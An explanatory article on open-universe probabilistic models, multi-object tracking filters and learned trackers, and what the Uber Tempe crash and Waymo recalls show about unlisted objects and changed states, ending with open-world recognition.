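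*Probabilistic programming* is another way to write such models. The designer writes an ordinary program that makes random choices, and the system calculates which choices could have led to the observed result. For example, a program might roll three dice. If they total 13, there are 21 equally likely combinations, and the second die is even in 12 of them, so the probability that it is even is about 57%. A program can also create a random number of objects, such as aircraft, and the system can then infer how many there were.

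### New individuals, but not new types

An open-universe model can add a fourth house or a hundredth earthquake, but only because somebody has already defined "house" and "earthquake". *Of Starships and Klingons* (Laskey and da Costa, 2005) illustrates this with a related system, multi-entity Bayesian networks. Its example, based on *Star Trek*, allows any number of starships, including cloaked ships detectable only by a slight magnetic disturbance. But the possible types of entity come from a declared list, and so do the species that might operate a ship: friends, Klingons, Romulans and "Unknown".

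The "Unknown" category lumps all unlisted species together, a weakness it shares with the single token that older language systems used for every unfamiliar word. If the crew meets one unlisted species that is friendly and another that is hostile, the model pools the encounters with both. After nine peaceful encounters with the first, it would underestimate the danger from the second.

A designer can fix this particular problem by treating species as objects too. A number statement would leave the number of species open, and each species would have its own level of hostility. The model could then learn that the two species behave differently. A Dirichlet process similarly gives every new category its own average reading.

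But the new species would still have only the properties that the designer had defined, such as hostility and the ability to cloak. If one of them could disable a ship's sensors from a distance, the model would have no variable for this ability and might attribute the resulting gaps in the data to ordinary sensor failures. NET-VISA has a similar limit. It must treat any unfamiliar source of vibrations as an event with a location, depth and magnitude, as an after-effect of another signal, or as a false alarm.

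Learning new properties and relationships from data is much harder than learning the numbers in an existing model. A program would have to invent a variable, decide which other variables it affects, and judge whether the improvement in fit justifies the extra complexity. *Unifying Logic and Probability* concluded that researchers knew little about how to do this with a feasible amount of computation.

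## How do tracking systems handle objects that appear, disappear or change?

An open-universe model can infer how many aircraft are near an airport from one radar picture. A tracking system has to update that estimate after each turn of the dish, called a *scan*. It also has to work out which aircraft is which, because the blips are unlabelled. It has to allow for aircraft that arrive, land or go undetected, and for false alarms caused by birds, rain or electrical noise.

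A *track* is a tracking system's record of one supposed object. Trackers routinely create and delete tracks, so they can handle new objects, which an ordinary Bayesian network cannot represent.

### Data association

*Data association* means deciding which observation came from which object. Most trackers start by predicting where each object should be, usually with a *Kalman filter*, which works from the object's last position and speed and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. If it predicts 100 m with a variance of 4 and the radar measures 106 m with a variance of 8, the new estimate is 102 m, because the prediction has half the variance and so gets twice the weight.

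The tracker then draws a *gate* around each prediction and ignores blips outside it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares ways of matching the remaining blips to tracks. Global nearest-neighbour association picks the single best set of pairings, which works well unless two sets are almost equally good. Joint probabilistic data association updates each track with all the plausible blips, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one blip would put the aircraft at 98 m and another at 104 m, with probabilities of 75% and 25%. The new estimate is 99.5 m, and the filter increases the estimate's uncertainty because the two positions differ.

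Considering every possible explanation of the detections soon becomes impractical. Ristic, Beard and Fantacci (2016), in *An Overview of Particle Methods for Random Finite Set Models*, count 13 ways to match two objects with three detections. Either neither object was detected (1 way), one was (2 × 3 = 6 ways), or both were (3 × 2 = 6 ways). Five objects and five detections give 1,546 ways, and ten of each give 234,662,231. The numbers also multiply from scan to scan, so five scans with 13 possibilities each give 371,293 histories. These counts don't distinguish between a false alarm and a new object. If each unmatched detection could be either, the first 13 possibilities become 44.

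### Multiple-hypothesis tracking

*Multiple-hypothesis tracking* keeps several possible explanations of the data until later scans show which is right. *Forty Years of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (Chong, Mori and Reid, 2019) traces the method to naval surveillance in the 1970s, when reports of ships were so sparse that position alone was often not enough to tell which ship was which. A tracker could delay the decision until a more informative report arrived.

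A hypothesis explains the origin of every blip so far. To extend it by one scan, the tracker multiplies its probability by a factor for each new event:

- a known object produces a blip: p_D × the density of blips expected from it at that spot
- a known object produces no blip: 1 − p_D
- a blip is a false alarm: the density of false alarms
- a blip is the first from a new object: the density of new objects

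Suppose a tracker has one track, the detection probability p_D is 0.9, and the densities of false alarms and new objects are 0.01 and 0.001 per metre. The table shows how the tracker would explain a single blip close to the predicted position, where the track's density is 0.05, and one farther away, where it is 0.0005.

| Explanation | Weight | Close blip | Distant blip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blip from the known object | 0.9 × density | 98% | 29% |
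| Object missed, blip a false alarm | 0.1 × 0.01 | 2% | 65% |
| Object missed, blip from a new object | 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.2% | 6% |

A tracker that had to choose at once would discard the distant blip as a false alarm. A multiple-hypothesis tracker can keep all three explanations. If the next scan has a blip a little farther along the same line, the false-alarm explanation loses most of its probability.

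To limit the number of hypotheses, trackers drop the least probable ones and merge those whose tracks are nearly the same. They also split the scene into clusters that cannot affect one another. If ten aircraft and ten blips form two distant groups, each with five aircraft and five blips, the tracker needs only 1,546 hypotheses for each group instead of 234 million for the whole scene.

Many newer versions store a tree of possible histories for each object and assemble complete hypotheses only when needed. They usually apply *N-scan pruning*, in which the tracker finds the best current hypothesis, checks how it explained the blips N scans ago, and deletes every branch that explained them differently. If N is 3, each decision becomes final after three scans, so even a decisive report on the fourth can't change it.

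Chong and colleagues also describe problems that remain after pruning. When the best hypothesis changes, tracks on an operator's screen may jump or swap labels. The standard method also assumes that each blip comes from at most one object, which fails when two aircraft fly so close together that the radar shows them as one blip. Even so, multiple-hypothesis tracking is at the core of many surveillance systems in service.

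### Is the object gone or hidden?

The *existence probability* is a tracker's probability that a supposed object is really there. The *Bernoulli filter* calculates it for a single object that may come and go. Let r be the current existence probability, p_S the chance that an existing object survives to the next scan, and p_B the chance that one appears if none was there. "Survives" means only that the object stays in the area. Ristic and colleagues give the prediction as

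r_pred = p_S × r + p_B × (1 − r)

If the scan then shows no blip, the filter applies Bayes' rule:

r_new = r_pred × (1 − p_D) / (1 − r_pred × p_D)

The numerator is the chance that the object is there and the radar missed it. The denominator is the chance of no blip, whether or not the object is there.

Suppose an object's existence probability r is 0.9, its survival probability p_S is 0.95 and the birth probability p_B is 0.01. The predicted existence probability is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.856. If the detection probability p_D is 0.9, one missed detection lowers this to 0.0856/0.2296, or about 0.37, and a second lowers it to about 0.05. If the tracker has a map showing that the object is passing behind a hill, where p_D is only 0.1, one miss lowers 0.856 only to about 0.84.

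| | In plain view (p_D = 0.9) | Known to be hidden (p_D = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the first miss | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| After one miss | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| After two misses | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| After three misses | 0.01 | 0.73 |

The radar data are identical in both columns, so distinguishing an aircraft that has left from one that is hidden depends on how well the tracker models what the sensor can detect. Without the map, the tracker would delete an aircraft that is still behind the hill. If the map wrongly included a hill, the tracker would keep a track for an aircraft that left several scans ago.

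The calculation is simpler with odds. A miss multiplies the odds of existence by 1 − p_D, which is 0.1 for an object in plain view. A single blip multiplies them by 1 − p_D + p_D × L, where L is the density of blips expected from the object at that spot divided by the density of false alarms. If L is 20, this factor is 18.1. In the example, the next predicted probability of existence after one miss is 0.36, and such a blip would raise it to 0.91.

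A missed detection is also evidence about where the object is. *Split Happens!* (2022) describes a Bernoulli filter whose detection probability depends on whether the object is within the sensor's field of view. Suppose a pedestrian, if present, has a 70% chance of being on an open pavement and a 30% chance of being behind a parked truck. A camera detects people on the pavement with probability 0.9 but cannot detect anyone behind the truck. If it detects nobody, the existence probability falls only from 0.856 to 0.69, and the chance that the pedestrian, if present, is behind the truck rises to 81%.

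*Bernoulli Filtering for Multi-Sensor Tracking with Thresholded Measurements* (Zetterqvist, Gustafsson and Hendeby, 2026) measured the effect of misjudging whether a sensor can detect an object. In the simulation, a radio transmitter appeared at step 10 and disappeared at step 70. Four sensors faced in different directions and reported only signals above a threshold, so usually only some of them could detect it. A conventional filter assumed that each sensor had a 0.9 chance of detecting the transmitter wherever it was. If three sensors report nothing, this filter multiplies the odds that the transmitter exists by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or a thousandth, even if the transmitter was never in their range.

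A filter that calculated each sensor's detection probability from the threshold had 53.9% less error, on a measure that combines position errors, missed objects and false alarms. It also had 35.7% less error than a filter that estimated the detection probabilities as it ran. These are best-case figures, because the filter used the same threshold and sensor model as the simulation. When Zetterqvist and colleagues set the filter's threshold too low, it predicted signals that never came and temporarily lost the transmitter. When they set it too high, the filter treated most genuine signals as false alarms.

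### Objects that no sensor has detected

A tracker that follows many objects also needs an existence probability for each new track. The filter in *Marginal multi-Bernoulli filters* (Williams, 2012) starts a track for every blip and sets its existence probability to the expected share of blips at that spot that are first detections of real objects. If false alarms there are four times as common as first detections, the new track starts at 20%. If L is 20, a second blip in the right place would raise it above 80%. One hypothesis about a track can therefore cover three possibilities: the object never existed, it existed but has gone, or it is still there.

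To calculate the share of first detections, the tracker must estimate how many objects are present but have never produced a blip. Suppose an average of 0.1 aircraft enter a region per scan, each has a 95% chance of staying until the next scan, and the radar has been pointing elsewhere for 20 scans. If the region was empty at the start, the expected number of undetected aircraft is 1.28. One look with a detection probability of 0.9 reduces it to 0.13. If false alarms are much more common than new aircraft, a blip on that first look is ten times as likely to be a real aircraft as one on an immediate second look. The same estimate is useful when a radar is first switched on, since a lack of earlier data doesn't mean the sky is empty.

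### Random finite sets and the PHD filter

A *random finite set* is a set in which both the number of members and their properties are uncertain. A tracker that treats the objects as one such set and the blips as another can apply Bayes' rule without first fixing the number of objects. The exact calculation still has to include all the ways of matching objects with blips, so practical filters use approximations.

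The *probability hypothesis density* (PHD) filter stores a single function D(x), the expected density of objects at each point x. If x is a position along a road, the area under D between two points is the expected number of vehicles between them. Peaks in D show where individual vehicles probably are. The prediction step is

D_pred(x) = b(x) + p_S × ∫ π(x | x′) D(x′) dx′

Here b(x) is the expected density of new objects, and π(x | x′) is the probability density for an object moving from x′ to x. Births add to the expected total, and deaths remove a share of it. With two expected vehicles, a survival probability of 0.95 and 0.1 expected births, the predicted total is 0.95 × 2 + 0.1 = 2. *State Estimation* (2026) describes a version in which existing objects can also produce new ones, such as an aircraft releasing a drone.

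The filter then updates D with the set of detections, Z:

D_new(x) = [1 − p_D + Σ_z p_D g(z | x) / (κ(z) + p_D ∫ g(z | x′) D_pred(x′) dx′)] × D_pred(x)

The sum runs over every detection z in Z. The function g(z | x) is the density of detections expected from an object at x, and κ(z) is the density of false alarms. The first part, 1 − p_D, keeps some density for objects the sensor missed. Each detection adds between zero and one expected object. If the predicted objects are expected to produce detections at z with a density of 0.08, and false alarms have a density of 0.02, the detection adds 0.08/0.10, or 0.8 of an object, spread over the places the detection could have come from.

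The PHD filter doesn't match blips to objects, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of objects. But Ristic and colleagues call the density a very crude approximation. If the expected number of objects is 0.856 and the sensor misses the object, the PHD filter multiplies that number by 0.1 and gets 0.086, whereas the Bernoulli filter gets 0.37. The PHD filter's estimate is lower because it treats the number of objects as Poisson, which with a mean of 0.856 gives a 42% chance that there were no objects before the miss, compared with 14% in the Bernoulli filter.

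The PHD filter's output is also an unlabelled set of positions for each scan. It can report two aircraft before they cross and two afterwards without linking the later positions to the earlier ones. Newer filters label each object, which reintroduces data association. Williams found that association was already implicit in the exact random-set filter, and that the filter's hypotheses form trees much like those in multiple-hypothesis tracking.

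### Objects that change their behaviour

An object may also change how it moves, as when a parked car pulls out or an aircraft begins to turn. A Kalman filter that assumes straight flight will fall behind a turning aircraft. The *interacting multiple model* (IMM) filter therefore runs several Kalman filters at once, each with its own model of motion. *Variable Dimension IMM and GPB2 Filters for Tracking in Multiple Model Systems* (2026) calls it arguably the most widely used filter of its kind.

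Suppose a tracker has one model for straight flight and one for turning, with current probabilities of 90% and 10%, and a 5% chance of switching either way between scans. Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation*, set out the steps:

1. Predict the model probabilities, which become 86% and 14%.
2. Start each filter from a blend of the previous estimates. An aircraft that is turning now had a 32% chance of flying straight a moment ago (0.9 × 0.05/0.14), so the turning filter's starting point is 32% of the straight estimate plus 68% of the turning one.
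3. Run both filters and measure how well each predicted the new blip. If the blip has a density of 0.01 under straight flight and 0.10 under turning, the probabilities become 38% and 62%.
4. Combine the estimates. If the straight filter now puts the aircraft at 101 m and the turning filter at 109 m, the combined estimate is 106 m.

Two models allow more than a million sequences of behaviour over 20 scans, but the blending lets the filter run only two Kalman filters at each scan. It also makes the filter's answer approximate, even for simple linear motion, as *Filtering Jump Markov Systems with Partially Known Dynamics* (2025) points out.

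The designer also has to choose the switching probabilities. *Tracking shocked dust* (2011) followed dust particles in a plasma, using separate models for motion before, during and after a shock wave. It notes that faster switching tends to reduce the largest errors during a sudden change but increases errors in quiet periods.

### When no motion model fits

The list of motion models is fixed, so the IMM filter has the same weakness as a hidden Markov model with a missing state. Suppose a helicopter stops to hover, and its new position has a density of 0.0001 under straight flight and 0.00001 under turning. Both models predicted the position badly, but the filter scales their probabilities to sum to 1 and gives straight flight 98%. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) therefore advises choosing models that cover the full range of expected motion. Variable-structure versions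 change the set of active models during tracking, but they still need a way to generate candidate models.

A tracker can detect the problem by squaring the gap between each measurement and its prediction, then dividing by the expected variance. If the model fits, these scores should average 1. In the earlier Kalman example, the expected variance was 4 + 8, or 12, so a blip 18 m from the prediction scores 18²/12, or 27. A run of such scores is good evidence that no model on the list fits, although it doesn't show what the object is doing.

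If the blip falls outside the gate, the tracker doesn't make this comparison. It records a miss for the old track and may start a new one at the blip. A single helicopter that changed its behaviour then looks like one that vanished and another that appeared, and the new track has none of the old one's history. A change of class label can also cause a track to lose its history, as it did before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

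Designers can add a loose model that allows large random accelerations. It covers many kinds of unlisted motion, but its predictions are imprecise, so its gate has to be wide and lets in more false alarms.

Trackers can also learn from data. Mehrfard and colleagues tested KalmanNet, which uses a neural network to set the weight given to each measurement. They trained it on about three million radar measurements of vehicles and compared it with an IMM filter on two separately recorded drives, including one of a car driving in a figure of eight. The IMM filter generally had smaller and steadier errors, even though nobody had tuned it for the task. However, KalmanNet used only one model of motion, constant acceleration, while the IMM filter used several, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to learning and how much to the number of models.

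### Learned trackers

Learned systems have done better at data association. *Next Generation Multitarget Trackers* (2021) trained a transformer on simulated radar-like data and compared it with two leading random-set filters that had the correct model of the simulation. The transformer matched them in simple scenes and beat them in complex ones. *Can Deep Learning be Applied to Model-Based Multi-Object Tracking?* (Pinto, Hess and colleagues, 2022) reached the same conclusion over a wider range of tasks. Exact filters would have been unbeatable in these simulations, so the transformer's advantage must come from the approximations that practical filters make. Both studies could generate unlimited training data because they had an accurate model, which a designer facing unfamiliar objects would not have.

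Many recent video trackers combine learning with older methods. A neural network finds the people in each frame, a Kalman filter predicts where each will be next, and an assignment step pairs predictions with detections. A common test is DanceTrack, which *Beyond the Image Plane* (2026) describes as 100 videos, mostly of group dances, in which people who look alike cross paths and block one another from view.

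The same tracking results can score very differently in such tests, depending on the measure. Suppose a tracker follows two dancers for 100 frames and never misses either, but swaps their identities halfway through. MOTA, which counts misses, false alarms and identity switches, is 99%, because there are two switches among 200 correct detections. IDF1, which measures how consistently each identity stays with one person, is 50%. HOTA is the square root of the product of a detection score and an association score. Here those scores are 100% and 33%, so HOTA is 58%.

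*DOA-SORT* (2026) compared its tracker with three others on DanceTrack's validation videos, using the same person detector for all four. The table gives its tracker's lead over each of the others in percentage points.

| Compared with | HOTA | Association score | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 10.4 | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| OA-SORT | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| OC-SORT | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

DOA-SORT's lead over OC-SORT, a 2023 tracker that relies on motion alone, was not statistically significant. DOA-SORT had the higher HOTA in 14 videos and OC-SORT in 11. Small differences like this can also come from tuning. In *Occlusion-Aware SORT* (2026), which introduced OA-SORT, HOTA on the same videos ranged from 60.2 to 61.7 when two settings were changed.

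ByteTrack had fewer identity switches than DOA-SORT despite its lower scores. Its detection score was 11 points lower, so this may be partly because it detected fewer people and had fewer chances to confuse them. The number of switches also doesn't measure how long each mistake lasts.

Association remains much harder than detection. *The generator is the tracker* (2026) reports that specialised trackers reach a HOTA of 62 to 70 on DanceTrack's test videos. Their detection scores are around 80, but the association scores it lists for modern systems are only 45.8 to 59.0. The paper's own system replaces the separate detector and tracker with a generative model that paints each person in a colour that should stay the same throughout the video. Its association score of 44.1 beat OC-SORT's 38.3, but its detection score was only 37.6, which limited its HOTA to 40.3.

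### Recognising an object when it comes back

Many identity errors happen when one person blocks the view of another. *SAMOFT* (2026) gives examples from a baseline tracker on DanceTrack. One dancer got a new identity after being hidden, two others exchanged identities, and in a crowded scene one mistake led to several more. SAMOFT avoided these errors by outlining each person and following the movement of individual pixels. But it lists long periods of complete occlusion as an open problem, since a fully hidden person has no pixels to follow.

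*Re-identification* means recognising a returning object, usually by comparing its appearance with stored images. This works poorly when objects look alike, such as dancers in the same costume. A tracker can also use the object's predicted position, but the prediction becomes less certain with every frame the object is missing. In one difficult DanceTrack video, DOA-SORT scored 42.5 on IDF1, a measure of how consistently a tracker preserves identities, compared with 35.2 for OA-SORT. Its association score was still only 22.3.

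Many video trackers delete a track after a fixed number of frames without a match, often 30 (one second of ordinary video), instead of calculating an existence probability. A dancer hidden behind someone else for two seconds is then given a new identity when they reappear. A longer limit would preserve the dancer's identity, but it would also keep tracks for people who had left the stage, and the tracker might give one of their identities to a newcomer. An existence probability that took account of who was blocking whom from view could treat hidden dancers differently from those who had left.

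These trackers also depend on the detector's list of classes. A tracker built on a person detector can start a track for a dancer it has never encountered, but not for a dog that runs onto the stage. A radar tracker can follow almost anything that reflects enough of the signal, though a blip may contain little information about what the object is.

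## What do self-driving car crashes and recalls show about unlisted objects and changed states?

A self-driving car has to detect the things around it, label them, and predict where they will go. Investigators and regulators have published detailed accounts of failures at these tasks. The best documented is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

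### How Uber's system predicted movement

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, describes the car's software. The system labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (earlier positions) and its *goal*, meaning what an object of that class would normally do, such as a vehicle in a traffic lane continuing along that lane.

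The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. It considered them possible obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using that object's earlier positions.

Suppose a person 6 m to the side of a car's path walks towards the path at 1.4 m/s. From two positions half a second apart, the system can calculate this speed and predict that the person will reach the path in about 4 seconds. With only the latest position, it cannot calculate a speed, so it cannot predict that the person will come closer. A radar tracker avoids this problem because it can link successive positions without classifying the object.

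### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman. The table is based on the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). All the labels after the first came from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
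| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer to the right of her, as if she would stay where she was. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. The car was then about 22 m from the point of impact, travelling at 43 mph. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², so the car needed about 27 m to stop, even if the brakes reached full force at once.

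### A class for unknowns, with the wrong behaviour

The system had a class for unknown objects, "other", and put the woman in it several times. The failure was in how the system treated objects in that class. A better method of rejecting unfamiliar inputs would not have fixed this, because even if the system had labelled her "other" from start to finish, it would have treated her as stationary until she was in front of the car.

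The other two labels the system gave her, "vehicle" and "bicycle", also led to bad predictions. With either label, the system assumed her goal was to travel along the lane, but she was walking across it.

She belonged to a listed class, "pedestrian". According to the NTSB, the system never gave her that label because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and its design did not allow for jaywalking. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The designers had left out a common behaviour of a listed class. Even with the right label, the system would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, although it might have predicted her path from her speed if it had kept the label long enough.

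A safer rule would predict that unknown objects may keep moving as they have been. A car that predicts every unknown object will enter its lane will often brake unnecessarily, but Uber's rule treated objects as stationary when the system was least able to identify them.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also let the system predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross the road. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, the system labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of 88 m, and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped. Uber also tested the new software on the same crash that had prompted many of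 the changes.

### The operator, the brakes and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It did not consider the labelling errors the main cause. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

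Uber had also restricted the car's response to emergencies. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the system suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency and did not alert the operator during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

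The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's system disabled it while driving the car, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These results depend on the sensors working perfectly, but they suggest that an independent safety system could have made up for the labelling errors.

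The NTSB traced many of these problems to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit. It cited poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and a lack of measures to stop them from relying too heavily on the automation. In autumn 2017, for example, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB found that the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed to the crash.

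### Familiar things in a changed state

Several more recent failures involved things that were on the system's list but in an unusual condition. They come from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The explanations below are Waymo's own, because a company that recalls vehicles or software in the United States has to describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

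A car can fail to detect or recognise a change (perception), rely on a stored map that is wrong or out of date (mapping), or choose the wrong response to what it has detected (planning). Planning depends on predicting what other road users will do, so a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong response.

| Recall | Vehicles | Changed state | Fault stated by Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | School bus stopped with lights flashing or stop arm out | Prediction and planning |
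| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded road | Planning |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway lanes or ramps closed for construction | Perception, planning or both |

None of the three filings identifies mapping as the cause. In the simplest case, Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that an empty car detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it anyway. As in Tempe, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Waymo's interim remedy included map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood, but this does not mean that a bad map caused the failure.

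Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) mentions an earlier recall over poor predictions of how a towed vehicle would move. A towed vehicle is still a vehicle, but the tow truck determines its movement.

### Closed freeways

The June 2026 recall followed at least 13 entries into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one in Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. It also mentions "other events" but does not give their number.

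The two groups have different explanations. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them, which is a perception failure. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The filing does not state how many of the seven cars made each mistake, and Waymo left the separate cause field blank. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* opens by mentioning only a failure to recognise closures, omitting the possibility that some cars recognised the zone and entered it anyway.

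The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so a map could in principle have included them. The filing has no information on what Waymo's maps contained, so it is unclear whether the closures are comparable to the dropped route still listed in the airline's database. The closest detail in the filing is that the remedy includes better ways of identifying planned construction zones.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips while it worked on the problem. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed some freeway trips on 25 June. The software is meant to recognise construction zones more reliably and give them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Uber's system had no such cautious response for objects it classed as "other".

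### School buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to signal that children are getting on or off. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus but then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a software change, not a failure to recognise the bus. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. A car waiting for a school bus could now wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path. The rule against blocking priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the update.

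Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault. It installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, before filing the recall in December.

The incidents continued, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

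The car asked a person when it was unsure, as the theory of rejection recommends. But the usual calculation assumes that the person is right. With the earlier losses of 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for asking, the expected loss of asking rises from 1 to 1.5 if the person is wrong 5% of the time. This is the same expected loss as when the system answers by itself with 85% confidence.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA has not yet determined why. In the January incident, the car decided to move after a human gave it an answer, which suggests that at least some of the later cases had a different cause from the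 one in the recall.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. Waymo finished correcting the fault only about two months after it reached the road, and almost a year then passed before NHTSA opened the query. If there were 10 incidents in the 9 weeks before the fix and 15 in the 36 school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the real rates are not public because NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March.

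### What these cases can show about risk

Crash reports and recall filings are good evidence of how a system can fail but poor evidence of how often it does, because they rarely include the number of times it succeeded. Waymo's filing doesn't include the number of freeway construction zones its cars encountered during the period of the 13 known entries. If they encountered 1,300, they entered 1% of them. If they encountered 130,000, they entered 0.01%.

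Publicly known cases are also not a random sample. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first school-bus investigation, lists media reports as the reason for it. A car that encounters a strange object and slows down appropriately is unlikely to appear in the news or a recall.

Records of minor crashes can contain too little detail to identify the cause. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the remaining four, the test car hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane. The NTSB does not report how the system labelled the bollard, so we can't tell whether it failed to recognise a familiar object in an unusual state.

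Waymo's fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to company figures in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The company also reports 92% fewer accidents involving pedestrians. These comparisons depend on which human drivers, roads and types of crash Waymo chose, but small errors would be unlikely to explain differences this large.

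Even an accurate crash rate would not measure how well the cars handle unlisted objects and changed states. It combines those failures with every other kind of crash, so a car that responds badly to floods or closed roads could still have a low overall rate because it seldom encounters them. It also leaves out dangerous behaviour that injures no one. None of the school-bus incidents behind the December 2025 recall would count towards Waymo's injury rate, because none led to a collision.

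## How can a system learn a new category once it has noticed one?

A system that only rejects unknown inputs will keep rejecting inputs of the same kind. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defined a larger task, *open-world recognition*, in which the system rejects unknown inputs, people label them, and the system adds the new classes without retraining from scratch. Zhu and colleagues add a step before the labelling, in which the system sorts the rejected inputs into groups.

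### One example through the cycle

Suppose a camera in a nature reserve identifies animals by shoulder height alone. It knows badgers (28 cm on average), foxes (40 cm) and roe deer (70 cm). Bendale and Boult's method, the *nearest non-outlier* algorithm, stores the average features of each class. The score of an input x for class i is proportional to

1 − d(x, μᵢ)/τ

where d(x, μᵢ) is the distance from x to the class average and τ is a limit set in advance. The system picks the class with the highest score, or rejects the input if no score is above zero. If τ is 8 cm, the camera rejects any animal between 48 and 62 cm tall.

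Two new species, muntjac (a small deer) and wild boar, now move in. The next 1,000 pictures show 60 muntjac, 40 boar and 900 animals of known species. Half of the muntjac are under 48 cm, so the camera labels them as foxes. It rejects the other 30, along with 36 boar and 45 animals of known species. About 41% of the 111 rejected pictures therefore show known species.

The grouping step puts the 30 rejected muntjac, which average 50 cm, together with 15 young roe deer, which average 60 cm. A person looks at one picture and names the whole group "muntjac". Checking five random pictures would have given an 88% chance of finding a roe deer. Including the roe deer raises the new class's average from 50 cm to 53.3 cm and its upper limit from 58 cm to 61 cm, so the camera now labels a 60 cm roe deer as a muntjac instead of rejecting it.

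The muntjac that the camera mislabelled as foxes cause further errors if the camera also retrains on its own labels. Adding 30 muntjac with an average height of 46 cm to 100 real foxes raises the fox average to 41.4 cm. The upper limit of the fox class then rises to 49.4 cm, so the camera labels even more muntjac as foxes.

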